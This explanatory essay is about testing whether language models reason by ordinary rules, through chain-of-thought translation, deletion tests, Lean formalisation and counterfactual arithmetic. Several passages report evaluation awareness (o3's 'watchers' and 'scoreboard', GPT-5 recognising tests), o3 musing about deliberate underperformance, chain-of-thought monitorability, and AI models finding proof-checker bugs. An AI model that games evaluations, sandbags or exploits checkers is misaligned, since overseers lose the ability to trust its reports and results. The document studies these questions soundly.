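The first step is to collect as many uses of the odd expression as possible, preferably from problems with known answers. Another model of the same kind calculated the discounted price of grooming a dog as "$100 - $30 = $70", in the usual order. So training has not reversed the minus sign everywhere, and the translation has to be narrower: after "fewer than", swap the numbers. This translation is specific enough to be proved wrong, for example if the model writes "25 - 2" the next time "fewer than" comes up.

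The next step is to edit the chain of thought and let the model finish from the edited text. If the translation is right, replacing "2 - 25 = 23" with "25 - 2 = 23" should leave the answer at 23. To test whether the line matters, one can change its result to a wrong one, such as 21, and see whether the answer changes to match. One can then delete the line and compare the answers again.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI collected examples on a large scale for *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They read the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, at several points in its training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early on. Later the model used them more often, and more often to refer to something outside the scenario it had been given, such as whoever might be grading or monitoring it. Finding these terms took extensive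 manual review because each one looks like ordinary English.

A change in wording can also look like a false premise. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being tested but wrongly attributed the test to Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the model may not be mistaken, since it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. If "this is from Redwood" means "this is a safety test", the model has no false belief about who wrote the test.

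If deleting the passage lowers accuracy, the answer depended on something in the passage, but perhaps only on its length. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which meaningless strings of dots could substitute for a readable chain of thought. A good deletion test therefore needs a second version that replaces the passage with filler of the same length. If the filler restores accuracy, the answer did not depend on what the words meant.

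Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's answer can stay the same when an experimenter cuts its chain of reasoning short or corrupts it. *TRACE* (2026) interprets this as a sign that models often write the chain after settling on an answer. According to Quanta Magazine, a 2025 study of open models found that between 30% and 60% of their reasoning steps had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions. But some words matter a great deal. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) examines single tokens (words or pieces of words) after which a model's chance of solving a maths problem drops sharply. Removing one and letting the model continue recovers much of the lost performance. In one example the calculation error was somewhere else, so a word can affect a model's performance without being a mistaken step in the argument.

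### Jose's illegible chains

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) evaluated 14 reasoning models. Three of them, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose for the final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were easier to read. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and made the models answer from what was left, accuracy fell by 53%.

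That is a large effect, but cutting a chain short is cruder than deleting only the strange tokens, because it also removes any sensible steps after the cut. In an online discussion shortly before the paper came out, Jose guessed that removing only those tokens would make performance worse, "though not much worse".

A more basic problem with the R1 results is that the model may have been set up badly. R1 is an open model, and Jose used a copy run by a commercial provider, Targon. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist suspected Targon's setup and reran the experiment with another provider, Novita, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Both runs used 100 graduate-level science questions, with three attempts at each, and GPT-4o graded the reasoning for illegibility. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. In Jose's paper, 29.4% of the chains scored above 7, while none scored above 5 with Novita.

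The Novita copy was also more accurate, getting 29% of answers wrong against 40% for the Targon copy. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible, Novita got 48% wrong and Targon 78%. Reading the text alone would not have shown which copy was faulty. But since the Targon copy was both less readable and less accurate, a badly configured server is a much better explanation than R1 reasoning in a private language.

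Jose agreed that bad setups had contaminated the results and that the paper did not properly support some of its claims. But Jose still thought that models get some use out of illegible text, since it could help them even if readable reasoning would have helped more. The rerun does not contradict this, because nostalgebraist did not repeat the truncation test, so we don't know how much of the 53% fall would remain on a well-configured server. The lesson for testers is to run the same model on another server before translating anything.

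### "Disclaim", "illusions" and the explanations on offer

Faulty servers don't explain o3's strange wording, because OpenAI runs the model itself. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) quotes an o3 passage that includes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats words like "disclaim" more than ten times. In another passage, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", writes that it is going insane and should step back, and then returns to fairly ordinary English to discuss whether it has deliberately underperformed.

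Some of these uses may be translatable. In "But we also disclaim—they can't see internal reasoning", "disclaim" still works as a verb and could be replaced with "point out". But no translation makes sense of the same verb repeated ten times in a row. Outsiders can't run the deletion test either, because OpenAI does not publish its models' raw chains of thought, so the explanations below rest mostly on reading excerpts.

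One possibility is that the strange words are an efficient shorthand. MattN, a commenter on 1a3orn's essay, argues that the choice between "a firm plan" and "a robust plan" can pass information to the model's next step, and that training for correct answers will lead the model to use such choices. 1a3orn doubts this, since "firm" and "robust" already differ in meaning and a model could use that difference. If the words were an efficient new language, 1a3orn expects that their frequencies would follow the same statistical law as word frequencies in human languages, and that removing them would badly hurt performance.

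1a3orn also considers whether the unfamiliar words are leftover habits. An athlete who wins several games in red socks may keep wearing them, and reinforcement learning is even worse at separating causes from coincidences, because it makes everything in a successful attempt a little more likely, including stray words that happened to follow good reasoning. If so, deleting those words should have little or no effect on performance. Jose favours a version in which the leftover words have become slightly useful, perhaps because each extra word gives the model another round of computation. Schoen, who has read many of o3's chains of thought, strongly agreed, and quoted a Meta paper reporting that gibberish usually fades early in training but can increase later, when some of the attempts that contain it succeed.

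The repetitions may have a simpler origin. Another commenter, ACCount, notes that language models tend to repeat themselves anyway, so a loop could appear by chance and training could then reinforce it. A loop might even help, and 1a3orn compares it to going for a walk, since a hundred words of nonsense could push a stale line of thought into the past. Deleting the loop would then lower accuracy even though its words mean nothing, and only the version with filler could distinguish this from shorthand.

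### Why rewarding only the answer lets language drift

Sullivan and Koller defend another explanation, language drift. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the simplest version, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward doesn't depend on the text before the answer, so the wording of that text can drift away from normal usage. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, including their wording.

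Sullivan and Koller turn this into a theorem. Write *x* for a question, *z* for the chain of thought, *y* for the answer, P for the way people would respond and π for the model. They define language drift as

LD(π) = E[ KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ],

where E is the average over questions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much less likely the model is than people to produce the things people produce. It is zero when the two match, and becomes very large when the model almost never writes something that people fairly often write.

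The argument that RLVR sets no limit on drift uses a series of models. Successive models more often answer each question with the chain of thought that people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. The reward never falls, because the answer is the best one available. But ordinary reasoning becomes less and less likely, so the drift grows without limit. A similar series is impossible under supervised fine-tuning, where drift has a finite limit because a model that stopped writing the worked solutions would do worse at its training task.

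The theorem describes how far drift could go, but Sullivan and Koller are clear that RLVR alone doesn't make it happen. Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model it started from. They hypothesize that drift appears when the task is new to the model. If the model can already nearly solve the task, training only has to bring out that ability, but when training has to search for new behaviour, the model can pick up new language in the process.

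Sullivan and Koller tested this on grade-school maths with three small base models, training each five times with RLVR and five times with supervised training. Qwen could already answer many of the questions, and about two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma could answer very few at first and nearly tripled their accuracy. To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each chain of thought off at ten points and had three other models guess the answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. The design draws on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), by Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were worse on chains from RLVR than on chains from supervised training. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

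The hypothesis predicts this, but three models and one set of problems give it only modest support. The printed RLVR chains also use many words to restate the question, which could delay the point where a reader can guess the answer even if the reasoning is no harder to understand. The drift was also mild. One Llama model wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" when $100 was the groomer's fee, but every line is correct if "dog" is changed to "grooming".

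They also found that copies of Llama or Gemma that had gone through separate RLVR runs were worse at reading one another than copies that had gone through supervised training. Each run seems to have drifted in its own direction. That would make translation harder, because a glossary for one copy may not work for the others.

### Whether readable reasoning must cost performance

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem, which has the most worrying conclusion, is that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. They infer that developers can't keep chains of thought easy to monitor without giving up performance on the hardest tasks.

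The proof doesn't support this, because its measure of drift counts the answers as well as the reasoning. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the best answer. People sometimes give other answers, and that difference alone makes the model's drift infinite.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose that people answer some question correctly 90% of the time and give one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever reasoning they write first. A model writes exactly as people write, but gives the wrong answer with probability *w*. Its drift is

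0.9 ln(0.9 / (1 − w)) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / w).

At *w* = 10% the drift is zero. It rises to about 0.14 at 1% and about 0.83 at one in 100,000, and it keeps growing as errors become rarer. A second model that matches people perfectly half the time, and otherwise writes gibberish that people would almost never produce, has a drift of about ln 2, or 0.69. So by this measure, a model that always writes plain English and has an error rate of one in 100,000 has drifted further than one that writes gibberish half the time.

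Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, but maintain that it is still language drift. They argue from tasks that people usually get wrong. If a model keeps writing the reasoning that leads people to wrong answers but then gives right ones, they say, the meaning of that reasoning must have changed. That is true of such a model, but a model could instead write the correct, readable solution that only a few experts would find. It would still count as drifting, because it no longer writes the common mistakes.

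Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether making reasoning readable worsens performance in practice, and Sullivan and Koller report none on this theorem. DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language made its reasoning more readable and its performance slightly worse. That is evidence of a trade-off, though mixing languages may not be drift, since bilingual people do it too. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that, in the models it tested, training for correctness alone made reasoning only slightly less legible. This gave the least legible chains of the training methods compared, but their legibility score was 2.1 points below the original model's. The paper's own method, which also trains a model to write reasoning that other models can follow to the same answer, averaged 94.1.

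### Irrelevant text that still helps

Even readable text may not do what it appears to do. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained one group only on mazes and solutions. They trained a second group to write, before each answer, a record of the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, took to find the path. For a third group, they shuffled these records between mazes, so that each record described a search through the wrong maze.

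Models trained on solutions alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. Models trained with correct records solved 79.9%, and those trained with shuffled records solved 83.3%. On cave-like layouts, the models trained with shuffled records sometimes did much better than those trained with correct ones, with 95.4% against 62.1% in one comparison. Accuracy dipped when only some of the records were shuffled. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent text matters more than correct text.

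The experiment changed the training data, so it doesn't prove that models in general ignore what they write. A model that has only ever seen irrelevant records is likely to learn to ignore their content. Sullivan and Koller ran a test closer to the question here, on models trained in the usual ways. They replaced a model's chain of thought with one of similar length that it had written for a different problem, and measured the probability of its original answer. That probability fell in every run, typically by more than 0.8 for Qwen and by around 0.6 for the Llama models trained with RLVR. So these models did depend on what the text contained, though the chain from a different problem may also have actively misled them.

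The results for the maze models with correct records are a different reason for caution. When these models solved a maze of the familiar type, 97.7% of their records were valid searches. On the hardest mazes in a separate test, the figure was 51.8%, so almost half of the correct answers followed a search that contained an error. A tester who took those records as the model's reasoning would conclude that it often broke the rules, even though its answers were right.

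### Kambhampati and Bubeck

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University whose group ran the maze experiments, generalizes from results like these in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025). He and his coauthors accept that the chain of thought improves answers and that people can sometimes read it as reasoning, but they think this readability may be an accident of training on human writing. They suggest that the model learns to add to each question whatever text makes a correct solution more likely, whether or not that text makes sense to anyone. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that models do "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning, and compared the chain of thought to mumbling words to jog one's memory.

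Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Quanta asked Bubeck whether it had relied on outside help such as proof-checking software. He answered that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could look at the chain of thought. But OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. The summary is enough to check the mathematics, but nobody can use it to test whether the model would still find the proof if a line of its reasoning were deleted.

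Bubeck also said that some of the critics' evidence came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He was talking about research at Apple, but the worry is also fair for the maze models, which are tiny and were trained only on mazes. But we can't tell from a correct proof of a hard theorem whether the text before it was a derivation or a very good prompt.

If the chain of thought is a derivation, changing a number in one step should change the answer to whatever follows from the new number. If it works as a cue, an edit should make the right answer more or less likely without leading to any particular new one. The swaps by Sullivan and Koller can't distinguish these two views, since they measured only how much less likely the original answer became. Changing 23 jewels to 21, as in the test at the start, could distinguish them, and the result might well vary between models, or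 even between lines of one chain.

A working translation removes one source of strangeness and lets a tester look for premises and rules in the translated text. A misconfigured server and a reinforced stumble both produce text that nobody can translate, so failing to find a translation is not a sign of different rules of inference. Fluent English doesn't guarantee ordinary reasoning either, because a model's internal procedure can differ from its written account. But a tester can still work from the model's conclusions. The test with the technician and the valve needs only the model's answer, so it would work even if the reasoning were unreadable.

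## Writing the argument out formally to list its premises

Once a tester knows what the words mean, the next check is to rewrite the argument in a formal language with a fixed set of rules. Unlike in the model's prose, every step must then apply one of those rules, and anything else the argument depends on must be stated as a premise, where people can examine it.

A tester can write the argument out formally by hand, but people tend to fill gaps in a derivation without noticing. Proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs, don't fill gaps this way. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice this takes a computer,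 because there are too many steps for a person to check.

### The alarm and the valve in Lean

Let S again stand for "the alarm is sounding" and V for "the valve is open". In Lean, the model's argument looks like this:

```
theorem alarm (S V : Prop) (h1 : S → V) (h2 : V) : S
```

S and V are propositions, `h1` and `h2` name the two premises, and the S at the end is the conclusion. Lean accepts the theorem only with a proof. It treats a proof of S → V as a function that turns any proof of S into a proof of V, so modus ponens means applying that function. Applying `h1` to `h2` fails because `h1` takes a proof of S and `h2` is a proof of V.

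One failed attempt doesn't show that no proof exists, but the maintenance worker who opens the valve by hand is a counterexample, so there can't be one. The argument needs another premise, and this version works:

```
theorem alarm (S V : Prop) (h1 : S → V) (h2 : V) (h3 : V → S) : S := h3 h2
```

The new premise, `h3`, is that the valve is open only when the alarm is sounding. The repaired proof applies `h3` to `h2` and never uses `h1`, the sentence about the alarm that the model was given.

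The model may have had some other premise in mind, but any premise that fills the gap has to imply `h3`. Suppose that X, together with S → V and V, yields S. V already implies S → V, so X and V are enough to yield S. By the deduction theorem, X then yields V → S, which is `h3`. A wiring diagram in which only the alarm circuit drives the valve would fill the gap, as would a direct reading of the alarm panel. If the model's reasoning was valid, the tester learns the least it must have relied on, but not which premise it had in mind.

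Someone could also write the bad rule itself into Lean, by declaring it as an axiom for all propositions P and Q:

```
axiom affirm (P Q : Prop) : (P → Q) → Q → P
```

The original conclusion can now be proved without `h3`, but so can any other statement, including false ones.

A weakness of formal reconstruction is that it keeps the rules fixed, so it turns every difference in reasoning into a difference in premises, even when the reasoner follows another rule. Noticing that rule requires reconstructing several arguments, such as the ones about the valve and the bakery, and comparing the premises that had to be added. If each argument needs the same sort of reversed conditional, the rule `affirm` describes the additions better than a growing list of separate beliefs.

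### A small kernel and a list of axioms

Every proof in Lean has to pass a component called the kernel, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as small and trusted. The rest of the system can search for proofs by any method, since the kernel checks the results. The kernel's rules include those for forming and applying functions, and for reasoning by induction about numbers and other structures.

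Users can also declare axioms in addition to these rules. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, warns that Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others. However, the command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the proof relies on, directly or through other theorems. If an author marks a gap in a proof with the keyword `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove anything.

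The repaired alarm theorem depends on no axioms, because `h3` is part of its statement. A reader looking for hidden premises therefore needs to check both the theorem's conditions and the list of axioms.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. Propositional extensionality (`propext`) makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, so that one can replace the other anywhere. `Quot.sound` applies when we group things together. For example, if we group the days of a year by weekday, it makes "the weekday of day 4" and "the weekday of day 11" the same object, because the two days belong to the same group. `Classical.choice`, the axiom of choice, takes a proof that a collection has at least one member and supplies a member, without giving a method for finding it.

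The law of excluded middle, "P or not P", is in neither the kernel nor this list. It is a theorem in *Init.Classical*, the part of Lean's library for classical reasoning. The proof, based on Diaconescu's theorem, builds two sets whose members depend on P and then chooses a member from each.

1. Let A contain 1, and also 0 if P is true. Let B contain 0, and also 1 if P is true.
2. Neither set is empty, so choice gives us a member *a* of A and a member *b* of B.
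3. By the definition of A, either *a* = 1 or P is true. By the definition of B, either *b* = 0 or P is true.
4. So either P is true, or *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.
5. If P were true, A and B would both contain 0 and 1. They would be the same set, and choice would pick the same member from it, so *a* = *b*.
6. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, then *a* and *b* differ, so P is not true. Line 4 therefore gives us "P or not P".

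The argument uses all three axioms. Choice gives line 2. Line 5 needs the principle that sets with the same members are equal, which Lean's textbook derives from `propext` and a principle about functions that follows from `Quot.sound`.

So in Lean, a principle that many people would call a law of logic follows from declared premises. An intuitionist can run `#print axioms` on a theorem and look for `Classical.choice`. Modus ponens can't be replaced by a premise in the same way because, as Carroll's Tortoise showed Achilles, we would still need a rule of inference to draw a conclusion from that premise.

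The list covers only the axioms used in one proof of a theorem, and another proof might need fewer. In an example from Lean's reference manual, a function takes a number and returns it if it is odd, or the next number if it is even. Anyone can check whether a number is odd by dividing by 2, so an intuitionist has no objection to the result. But the proof that the function works uses a general-purpose command to split into cases. That command relies on excluded middle, so the list includes all three axioms.

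Hales addresses the worry that the kernel's own rules contain something exotic by citing a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translated standard set theory into the type theory behind Lean, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with additional axioms about very large infinite sets. A rule in one system can therefore be treated as a consequence of axioms in the other, so people who accept those axioms have no reason to find Lean's rules deviant.

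### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the claim that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), there was no readable paper, and Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

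*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified this argument as correct a day later, even though it looks as alien as any. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already contributed the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted an exported copy of the proof.

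This answers the question about rules for the written argument, because the kernel would have rejected any step that relied on a private rule of Claude's, unless the library declared that rule as an axiom. The communities' statement doesn't list the axioms, but two of the checkers, `con-leche` and `con-ron`, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is sound. So mathematicians who accept set theory have to accept the conclusion, however strange they find the argument.

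A bug in the kernel could make it accept a deviant step without listing it anywhere. This was a real concern in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. Breitner, who wrote `con-leche`, reports a short spike of them in Lean and other proof assistants, though he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked. The Riemann proof could depend on a bug only if all the independent checkers shared it, including those that have been proved correct.

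The argument's overall structure is also familiar. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map of the code, describes a hard estimate about certain sums over primes, followed by an analytic argument that a zero to the right of the critical line would conflict with the estimate. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left. At this level the proof is modus tollens. A zero off the line would have a consequence that doesn't occur, so there is no such zero. The project also checked the analytic part separately, with the estimate as an explicit premise. A number theorist who wants to understand the proof can therefore accept that part and concentrate on where the estimate comes from.

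Length alone is a poor sign of alien reasoning. In September 2026 Anthropic released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 13 million lines but followed a human argument. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, identifies the argument as a 1995 exposition of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Much of the length of such code comes from spelling out background that a human author would cite. That can't fully explain the length of the Riemann proof, since even the written versions were enormous.

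Readable prose is not a reliable sign of sound reasoning either. Torres notes that a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human, Alessandro Masullo, was posted on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### What mathematicians do find unfamiliar

If AI mathematics uses the usual rules of inference, something else must explain why it often seems different. Gowers (2026) considered this question in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He observed that nearly all the most famous AI results so far were examples or counterexamples, such as the first non-sofic group, which group theorists had sought for years.

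Gowers argues against the idea that models are better at a particular logical form, statements that something exists. He compares two results proved by humans. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Gluskin proved that in every dimension there are two normed spaces (spaces with a notion of length) that are very far apart, in a standard sense. Written out, both statements have the form "there is a constant such that for every number *n* there exist objects with a certain property". Yet mathematicians regard Vinogradov's result as a theorem and Gluskin's as an example, because the difficulty lies in different places.

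Gowers instead proposed that models can draw on an enormous amount of mathematics and make a great many failed attempts, so they do well on problems that can be solved by trying many fairly standard ideas until one works. Experts who looked closely at the solutions often said that a good specialist could have found the approach with the right small hint. He thought the models were weaker at judging whether an approach was getting anywhere, an ability he called a "nose". GPT-5.6 Pro would output claims that it had reduced an open problem to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without progress.

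Gowers expected his account to date quickly, but the most famous AI result since then, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, isn't a counterexample. Torres cites a description of the proof as the result of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, rather than a single prompt.

The style still takes some getting used to. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Human authors usually choose a proof partly to show readers why the result holds, and a library that only has to satisfy a checker needn't do that. But a clumsy proof and an elegant one can use exactly the same rules. The differences Gowers and Buzzard describe are in which valid steps someone looks for and which they keep.

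### What the checker does not certify

A checked proof is better evidence that the argument is valid than that the model reasons validly. Lean's kernel rejects every invalid step, so the finished proof would follow Lean's rules even if the model had guessed at random or regularly affirmed the consequent. A tester would learn more from the failed drafts. If the model kept making the same kind of invalid step in both algebra and geometry, that would be a reason to suspect that it was using a nonstandard rule of inference.

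The proof also leaves out the judgments that guided the search. When a mathematician thinks that a lemma is probably true, or that an approach looks hopeless, they are extending patterns from past cases. Their ways of doing this are inferential principles in the broad sense, and a model's could be quite unlike ours. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. Checking the proof in Lean can confirm that the suggestion worked, but it can't show why Claude made it.

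Translating an argument into Lean can also remove a premise by mistake. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), another of Buzzard's posts, gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It leaves out the ordinary theorem's condition that the numbers are positive, which is easy to forget. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed, and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

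That example is two lines long. When Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions behind the statement took around 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it. That is reasonable, since a misstated version of a hard theorem will usually be false, but a proof would not rule out a misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove.

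Sometimes the code proves something other than the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and on the Xena blog, Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper has a proof of Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that Lean had checked the whole argument, when it had checked only part of it.

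### Arguments outside mathematics

Most arguments that people want to check don't have a Mathlib behind them. Suppose a model advises closing the plant on Thursday because the alarm has sounded twice this month. Nobody is likely to produce an agreed formal definition of "should close". But a tester can treat whole sentences as units and write down the skeleton:

1. The alarm has sounded twice this month. (given)
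2. If it has sounded twice in a month, the valve is probably faulty. (added)
3. If the valve is probably faulty, the plant should close on Thursday. (added)
4. The plant should close on Thursday. (from 1, 2 and 3)

This reconstruction is crude, and others are possible. For example, the model might be relying on a safety regulation that has nothing to do with faults. But writing out the argument turns a vague sense that the advice is odd into a specific disagreement. An engineer might accept line 2 but reject line 3 because a day's closure costs more than a faulty valve, and could then ask the model about costs rather than logic. Writing out the lines also makes it easier to notice when a word changes meaning between them, as "faulty" would if it meant "slightly worn" in line 2 and "dangerous" in line 3.

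Long chains of such lines need care, because deduction preserves truth but not high probability. If an argument has five links and each independently holds 90% of the time, all five hold only about 59% of the time. Arguments like this are better written with probability theory as the fixed system and the probabilities listed as premises. For the reasoner who saw the open valve and gave a probability of 83%, the list would include a prior of 50%.

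The formal reconstruction will include a prior of 50% even if the reasoner ignores priors. But if the same reasoner's judgments about rare diseases, bakeries and burst pipes all require that prior, it would be odd to call it a separate belief about each subject.

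## Changing the model's premises and watching its conclusions

Writing an argument out formally shows which premises would make it valid, but not whether the model relies on them. To find out, a tester can run a counterfactual test by changing one premise, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the conclusion changes as the ordinary rule of inference requires. Telling the model that a technician opens the valve every Tuesday with the alarm silent was a simple example.

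The technician example is a weak test on its own, because the model only has to drop a conclusion, and it might do that because the extra sentence made it cautious. A better test changes a premise so that a specific new conclusion follows, which the model is unlikely to reach by luck. Arithmetic is convenient for this.

### Adding in base 9

"75" means seven tens and five in base 10, but seven nines and five in base 9, where the only digits are 0 to 8. We add the same way in both, working column by column from the right and carrying whenever a column reaches the base. Carrying works for any numbers in any base, so it is general in the way a rule of logic is, although it isn't one.

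Suppose someone asks a model for 75 + 48 and says that all the numbers are in base 9. In the right-hand column, 5 + 8 makes thirteen, which is one nine and four, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the left-hand column, 7 + 4 + 1 makes twelve, which is one nine and three. The answer is 134, whereas in base 10 it would be 123, and the only thing that has changed is the premise about the base.

The five explanations of a strange conclusion predict different wrong answers. Asked for 75 + 48 in base 9, a model that adds correctly but keeps the premise that numbers are in base 10 will answer 123. A model that misunderstands the wording may read 75 and 48 as base-10 numbers, write their sum in base 9, and answer 146. Slips should vary from problem to problem; here, forgetting to carry the 1 from the units column would give 124. A model with a deviant rule, such as never carrying, would answer 24, but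 it would make the same mistake in base 10 and answer 13. A patchwork should do well in bases common in the training text and badly in rare ones, even though the procedure is the same.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit additions in each of five bases. When they prompted it to think step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 but only 38.6% right in base 9. GPT-4 might have ignored or misunderstood the instruction about the base, so as a control they also asked it for the next whole number after a given one. In base 9, for example, 40 comes after 38. GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so it had mostly understood what base 9 was.

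The paper tested ten other tasks the same way, with similar results. In one, the model had to give the coordinates of objects from descriptions such as "north of the desk". GPT-4 got 98% of these right on an ordinary map and 9% right when the map was rotated 180 degrees. It still correctly stated, every time, which way each compass direction now pointed, so a model can state a new premise correctly and then not use it.

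GPT-4's near-perfect score in base 10 makes a deviant rule of addition unlikely. There is some evidence of a patchwork of skills, since GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use (60.2% and 74.0%), than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. However, when Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. The examples could show how to carry at nine but couldn't supply the answers to a thousand other sums, so GPT-4 must have been able to apply a fairly general procedure to new numbers. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

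The comparison between bases isn't perfectly fair either. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and people would probably also do worse in base 9 if they had to hurry. Wu and colleagues suggest that people would do as well in base 9 as in base 10 given enough time to check their work, as we would expect if their errors were slips.

### What a wrong answer leaves open

Suppose the model answers 123. It may have a general procedure for addition but have failed to drop the premise that numbers are in base 10. Or it may have no general procedure and have memorized many base-10 sums, then used the closest one. Asking for the next number after 38 doesn't show which explanation is right, because applying a premise once is easier than applying it throughout a calculation.

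The same problem affects more recent experiments. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models on problems whose rules contradicted what the models had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes this to models reciting what they remember instead of reasoning from the new premise, and an example of a model's chain of thought supports this. But the scores alone don't show whether the models did that or accepted the new premises and then made mistakes.

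One approach is to change something that carries no information about the rule. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, using small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1. On questions like "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?" (the answer is 12), the models usually went straight to an answer without checking it. When the researchers forced the chain of thought to begin with a word like "Okay", the models tended to reconsider their steps, and accuracy rose by up to 60%. Since "Okay" contains no information about base-7 arithmetic, the models must already have had a working procedure for the questions it helped them get right, but their usual way of answering did not use it.

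Repeated attempts can show something similar. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models problems in base 7 and base 10, with 32 attempts at each. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once, even with ten-digit numbers. The smallest model solved only 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt, but 98% of them within 32 attempts. Such a sum has several hundred possible answers, so blind guessing would rarely find the right one. The model seems to have the rule for base-7 addition but follow it only a small part of the time, which is possible on the account that Gottlieb and colleagues drew on.

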